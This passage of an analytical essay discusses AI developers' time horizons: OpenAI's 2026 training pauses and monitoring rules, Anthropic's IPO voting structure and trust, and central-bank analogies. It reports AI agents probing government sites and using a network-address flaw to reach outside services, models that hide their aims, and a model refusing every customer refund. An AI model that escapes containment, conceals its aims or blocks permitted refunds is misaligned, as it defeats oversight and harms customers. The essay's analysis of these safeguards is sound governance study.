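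OpenAI announced a larger slowdown on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

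OpenAI also tightened its monitoring rules. Its monitoring had concentrated on internal use of its strongest models and on their main training runs, but OpenAI now required it whenever a model at or above the level of its Sol model used tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

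In September OpenAI halted training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the announcement came just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again. Training restarted on October 1 after 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). The same article reports that experimental models had used a flaw in the internet's address system to reach outside services.

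Further safeguards followed. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets rules under which frontier training has no live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine the company's models and safeguards from inside.

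Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", as The Rupture Brief reports. It is hard to judge how much the pause hurt the company. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between September and the end of November, but Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) connects this with the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. The restraint was also limited. Axios noted in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. By September, OpenAI planned to release Astra widely while reserving its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which could put them under pressure over earnings as well as from rivals.

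OpenAI gave up 25 days of some of its most important training while rivals carried on. A developer that thought a month's delay would probably ruin it would be very unlikely to do that unless it saw a very large danger in continuing. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI did not expect a short delay to ruin it.

They are weaker evidence of a long horizon. An agent that escapes from a test can cause lawsuits and bad publicity within weeks, so even a developer concerned only with the current quarter would want to stop it. Lawmakers were also pressing the companies to slow down. OpenAI's use of outside assessors is better evidence of patience, because the company bears the inconvenience now and would gain mainly from trust that their findings might build over several years.

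### The withheld cryptographic methods

In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld research results that would have brought either of them considerable prestige. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, the companies announced that they had told the US government about the findings and restricted access to them, and that they would not publish their methods (Anthropic, 2026). Neither company rushed to publish, even though they were rivals with similar results and scientists usually get credit for publishing first.

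The decision was only partly voluntary. According to a New York Times report relayed by Ghosts in the Machine, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The companies also had a direct interest in secrecy, because they do not expect to finish moving their systems to safer standards until the first half of 2027.

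Withholding the methods probably cost the companies little revenue, and it did not commit them to slower research. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If so, adversaries may find the withheld methods too, yet the companies still thought secrecy was worthwhile to give defenders more time. A delay can be valuable even if a competitor eventually makes the same discovery. This is also a reason to doubt that a developer that pauses alone achieves nothing.

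### Short horizons and changed beliefs about risk

A developer that cuts its safety testing may care less about the future than it used to, or it may now believe that its models are less dangerous. The timing of the harms it stops testing for can help distinguish these two explanations. Suppose one test costs 5 and prevents a harm of 100 that would otherwise have a 10% chance of happening one year from now. A second test costs the same and prevents an equally likely harm five years from now.

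| Developer | Value today of preventing the harm in one year | Value today of preventing the harm in five years | Tests it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts at 10% | 9.1 | 6.2 | both |
| Discounts at 25%, or at 10% with a displacement risk of about 15% | 8.0 | 3.3 | the first |
| Discounts at 10%, but puts each probability at 4% | 3.6 | 2.5 | neither |

A developer with a short horizon mainly cuts protection against distant harms, while one with a lower estimate of the danger cuts protection against near and distant harms alike. OpenAI's new safeguards largely address present harms from agents that break out or attack other systems. Anthropic's abandoned promise mattered most for future, more capable models. Both cases fit a short horizon, but a changed belief explains OpenAI's at least as well, because the company tightened its rules just after an incident showed that the danger was greater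 than it had thought.

An enforceable agreement that set the same limits for all developers would be another way to test why one of them had relaxed its safeguards. A developer that had done so for fear of being displaced should restore them. One that had stopped believing in the danger would see no reason to. One that expected to win decisively would resist the agreement, especially while it was ahead.

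OpenAI explains its own position by arguing that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to change developers' incentives. However, calling for limits requires little of a developer, and any kind of developer might do it while no agreement is in sight.

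Written risk estimates would be more informative if developers recorded them before deciding how long to test. If the estimated danger stayed the same or rose while testing became shorter, the developer could not have cut testing because it believed the danger had fallen. If the estimate fell first, the developer should be able to point to the experiment that lowered it. An estimate that fell only in the week a rival released a new model would be suspect, since people under pressure to launch can convince themselves that a product is safe. OpenAI's outside assessors could check this if the company let them compare the dates of its risk estimates with its release schedule.

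## Anthropic's stock-market filing and the protection of long-term decisions

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so the company now faces pressure from its share price as well as from rivals. It had prepared by giving control to people whom ordinary shareholders cannot remove. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the SEC requires before a company sells shares to the public, describes the arrangement. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes were meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders.

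Anthropic filed the document on October 26 and amended it on November 2, adding its third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration had taken effect and priced 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock-market debut, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed their first day at just over $97.

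### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This status lets directors turn down a profitable project because it would do harm later, but does little to force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests. The law also requires the company to report regularly on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

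The stronger protection comes from the share classes, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
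| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, none of whom has a financial interest in Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, was one of the four in office in October. The Trust can elect and remove most of the board, but it has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

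The Trust's right to elect a majority of the board matters only if the Trust uses it. Directors chosen by the Trust first made up a majority in April 2026, according to the business-ethics professor Ewan Kingston. One of them resigned in May. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still empty in October, which left the board with three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

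The founders vote their single Class F share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1% of the vote. That voting power lapses only after fewer than three of the seven founders have been members of their holding company for 90 consecutive days.

The Trust's power has no expiry date, but others can override it. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before Anthropic had created the founders' share, that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the Trust; loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks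 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some issues.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that the Trust would be unable to resist shareholders with a lot of money at stake. Public shareholders can no longer outvote anyone, but the founders and employees own shares too. The trustees, who have no financial interest, are therefore still subject to people who do, though these people chose to work at a company with Anthropic's stated purpose.

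### Pressures that votes cannot block

A hostile bidder cannot buy control of Anthropic, and a discontented fund cannot replace its directors. Shareholders can still refuse to buy more shares, and Anthropic will probably need to sell them more. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that the company had $112 billion in cash and $19 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. The November sale raised another $79 billion before fees, excluding shares sold by existing owners. But *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), citing the November amendment, reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing.

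Even if Anthropic had spent none of its cash since June, its funds would cover less than a quarter of those commitments. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company needs either rapid growth or new capital. If the share price fell by a third, raising a given sum would take 50% more shares. The founders would keep their votes, but every existing owner's financial stake would shrink further. A planned share issue is one reason managers in Stein's model care about the current price, and the founders' share does not remove that reason.

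Suppliers of computing power also have influence. In *Anthropic S-1*, Tsai (2026) quotes an article from The Register, a technology news site, which points out that Anthropic relies on competitors for much of its computing power. Amazon and Google sell both computing power and their own AI models. Their Class N shares carry no votes, but they can still raise their prices or serve their own projects first.

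Staff are a third source of pressure because Anthropic pays them partly in shares. They could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Researchers whose savings depend on the share price may dislike a decision that lowers it, and they can leave for a competitor. This pressure could also favour caution, since some researchers joined because of the company's safety aims and might leave if it dropped those aims.

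### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

The S-1 contains strong reasons for caution. Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also says that its models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

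The business plan nevertheless depends on speed. Mowshowitz says its core is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but it would adopt the other measures for pacing AI development only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

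It is hard to infer a company's real intentions from a prospectus, because lawyers write much of it to protect the company from lawsuits, and nearly every company warns that it may lose to competitors. A patient company could also refuse to slow down unless its rivals did too, or drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did earlier. Still, Anthropic's explanation does not involve shareholders. Founders who held every vote would face the same rivals, so the share classes cannot remove the company's main stated reason for hurrying.

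### As earnings become more informative

In Stein's model, a start-up's managers face little pressure because its current earnings reveal little about its future. Anthropic still resembles a start-up in this respect. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. A company trying to impress investors with its profits would have avoided that spending just before a share sale, yet investors still bought the shares.

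The protection should weaken as the business becomes more stable. In the earlier example of a manager about to sell a fifth of the shares, the required return on a one-year project was 38% when investors ignored current earnings and 120% when they took them into account. Extra votes for founders would not change either figure.

Revenue may already create some of this pressure. Mowshowitz describes 45% growth over three months as disappointing for Anthropic and uses prediction markets to estimate that the news cut the company's value by about 4%. If investors treat one quarter's sales as a sign of sales in many later quarters, managers can be tempted to release a model early or relax restrictions on its use, even while nobody cares about profit. Kedrosky notes that about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Such decisions could therefore affect sales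 quickly.

### How other listed companies have fared

Going public can change a company's research even when its founders stay. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that completed a stock-market listing with others that filed for one and then withdrew. He used movements in the Nasdaq index shortly after each filing to separate the effect of listing from differences in company strength, since a falling market makes companies withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. Listed companies produced about as many patents as those that stayed private, but their patents received roughly 40% fewer citations. Some of their best inventors left, and those who stayed produced less important work. The companies partly made up for this by buying outside technology.

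Extra votes for founders might not prevent these losses. Inventors may leave because they have become rich, and a newly listed company may buy technology because it now has the money. Anthropic's staff can now sell shares too, so losing researchers is a more immediate concern than a shareholder revolt.

Evidence on companies with unequal voting rights suggests that the benefits fade. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter in which technology companies with more than one share class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the difference, because founders with the most promising companies can demand them and still find buyers. Three years is also too short to test whether unequal voting rights protect long-term decisions.

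Studies that follow companies for longer are less favourable to unequal voting rights. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, a 2018 working paper by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, found that companies with unequal votes start out with higher valuations than similar companies with equal votes, but lose this advantage within about six to nine years. The gap between the controlling owners' votes and their financial stakes also tends to widen as the company ages. *Sticking Around Too Long?*, a 2019 paper by Kim and Michaely, reports that as companies with unequal votes mature, their profit margins, innovation and labour productivity decline relative to companies with equal votes.

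At Anthropic, the gap between the founders' economic stake and their voting power is wide from the start. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 10% of the company combined. They have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the gains and losses and 50.1% of the general vote. Most founders in the studies made no such pledge, and they ran companies whose main purpose was profit. If Anthropic's share price is low years from now, it could mean that the founders wasted investors' money or that they gave up profit for safety, and investors could not tell which from the price alone.

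### Lessons from central banks

Governments have much longer experience of delegating decisions to people they cannot easily instruct. A government facing an election may push up inflation to create a brief boom. Most rich countries therefore leave interest rates to a central bank, and ministers cannot dismiss its governors at will.

Robert Barro and David Gordon explained the problem in two papers in 1983. Suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises employment by an amount worth 4 to the government, while inflation causes it a loss equal to half the square of the inflation rate in percent. If people expect no inflation, the government does best by choosing 4%, gaining 16 and losing 8. But people can work this out, so they will expect 4%. The government then gets 4% inflation without any extra employment, and is worse off by 8 than if it had been able to commit to zero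 inflation.

A concern for reputation can reduce inflation if the government is patient. Suppose people who have been deceived expect 4% the following year and then trust the government again. With a discount factor of δ, the lowest inflation that the government can credibly promise is

4(1 − δ) / (1 + δ).

That comes to 0.2% at a discount factor of 0.9 and 1.3% at 0.5. For a government that counts nothing after the next election, it is 4% again.

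Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker considers inflation four times as bad as the public does, inflation falls to 1% even if the banker cares only about this year. The solution therefore depends on the delegate's aims and doesn't require a longer horizon. However, such a banker also does too little to protect jobs when an oil shock or a banking crisis hits, so Rogoff recommended someone stricter than the public but not someone who cares only about inflation.

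By the same reasoning, the Trust's independence helps only if its directors care about distant harms more than other directors would. Mowshowitz doubts that they do, and sees the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its members' backgrounds include global health, national security, economics and physics. They may well resist a reckless plan, but having no shares in the company does not by itself give them a strong view on how fast to train the next model.

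The main evidence for independent central banks comes from comparisons between countries. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks and average inflation of about 3%, while Spain and New Zealand had some of the least independent banks and averaged about 8%. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relation to independence. The economist Adam Posen objected that countries with a powerful financial industry opposed to inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent bank, so the laws that make banks independent may explain less of the difference in inflation than the comparison suggests.

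Legal independence is also less useful where governments ignore it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where how often central bank governors lost their jobs predicted inflation better. Turkey's president dismissed the central bank's governor in March 2021, two days after the bank raised interest rates. The next governor cut rates that autumn although inflation was near 20%, and inflation passed 80% the following year.

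A similar dispute arose in the United States in August 2025, when President Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements on mortgage applications. He had been demanding lower interest rates. Federal law allows a president to remove a governor only for cause, so Cook's protection depended on what judges would accept as cause. She denied wrongdoing and sued, and the courts left her in office while they considered the case.

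Anthropic's trustees are less secure than central bankers. The trustees serve one-year terms, although they choose their own successors, while Federal Reserve governors serve terms of up to 14 years. A coalition inside Anthropic can overrule the Trust, whereas only legislators can rewrite a central bank's mandate. Outsiders can also check every month whether a central bank is meeting its inflation target, but they have no comparable measure of whether the Trust is serving humanity's long-term benefit.

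### Secure founders may still be impatient

Control removes the risk that shareholders will dismiss the founders, but the founders' effective discount rate also depends on other risks. Suppose founders discount at 10% and are deciding whether to keep a promise like the pump contract.

| Yearly chance that shareholders remove them | Yearly chance that a rival displaces the company | Value today of losing 1 a year | Promise |
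|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 4.3 | broken |
| 0% | 5% | 6.7 | kept |
| 8% | 15% | 3.0 | broken |
| 0% | 15% | 4.0 | broken |

Secure votes change the founders' decision if the rival is a modest threat, but if the threat is serious, the founders break the promise whether or not the votes are secure.

Founders' beliefs about AI may also put them in a hurry. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That risk alone would not make a founder break the pump promise, because even a 25% chance of disaster tomorrow would lower the value of the later losses only from 10 to 7.5. Expecting a decisive lead has a much larger effect, at least if the founders think the race will end in two or three years.

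The pledges to give shares away may either weaken or strengthen a founder's interest in the short-term share price. A founder who keeps only a fifth of a fortune has less to gain personally from a high price. But charities usually sell donated shares to pay for their work, so a founder who wants to fund a large programme next year has a reason to care about next year's price.

Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 shows why control of a company is a poor guide to how patiently it acts. That month it retreated from a long-term commitment by dropping its promise to pause training unilaterally. It was also refusing to let the US government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic now warns investors that the dispute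 could seriously harm its reputation even if it wins in court.

The same people ran the company when it made both decisions, months before they received the Class F share. The refusal is decent evidence that they will give up a lot for a principle, although it may also have pleased staff and some customers. A better test of the new structure would be a similar decision after the listing, preferably one that lowers the share price shortly before Anthropic has to raise money.

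### From a patient developer to a customer's agent

Even if the structure works and Anthropic plans decades ahead, a company that buys pumps through Claude still writes its own instructions and may care only about the current quarter. The trustees are several steps removed from that purchase. They elect directors, who supervise executives, who decide how to train the model, which then receives the customer's prompt. A preference for the long term can get lost at any of these steps.

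The vending-machine tests suggest that long-term control of a developer does not guarantee that its models will treat customers well. Anthropic had already had its Trust for years when its model Opus 4.7 refused every refund request from simulated customers, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 paid them all under the same instructions. Anthropic may never have trained the model with refunds in mind, so the result is better evidence of a gap between governance and training than of impatience among Anthropic's leaders.

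The dispute with the Pentagon shows that a developer can refuse a customer when it considers the matter important enough. A rule against cancelling contracts would be harder to impose, because cancelling is usually legal and sometimes right, for example when the pumps turn out to be dangerous. A model trained never to cancel would have the weakness of Rogoff's strict central banker, who keeps to the rule even when an exception is needed. A ban on lying to suppliers would need far fewer exceptions, so a patient developer could more easily impose it on every customer.

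Customers might accept more restrictions than one would expect. A deployer who discounts at 25% gains a net of only 1 by cancelling the pump contract. If such an offer comes once in twenty years, the freedom to cancel is worth about 0.05 a year. A supplier who knew that the agent would honour its contracts could easily cut its price by more than that. A manager who looks no further than the quarter would value the freedom at about 0.24 a year, so the price cut would have to be larger. The supplier would also need proof that the deployer could not replace or overrule the model after signing.

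The law does not yet provide that assurance. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic tells investors it is still unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation that deploys it. The coffee-machine maker's agent could therefore accept the pump supplier's terms in good faith, and the company could later argue that it had never agreed to them. Until courts settle the question, a supplier should ask the company itself to confirm in writing that it will honour what its agent signs.
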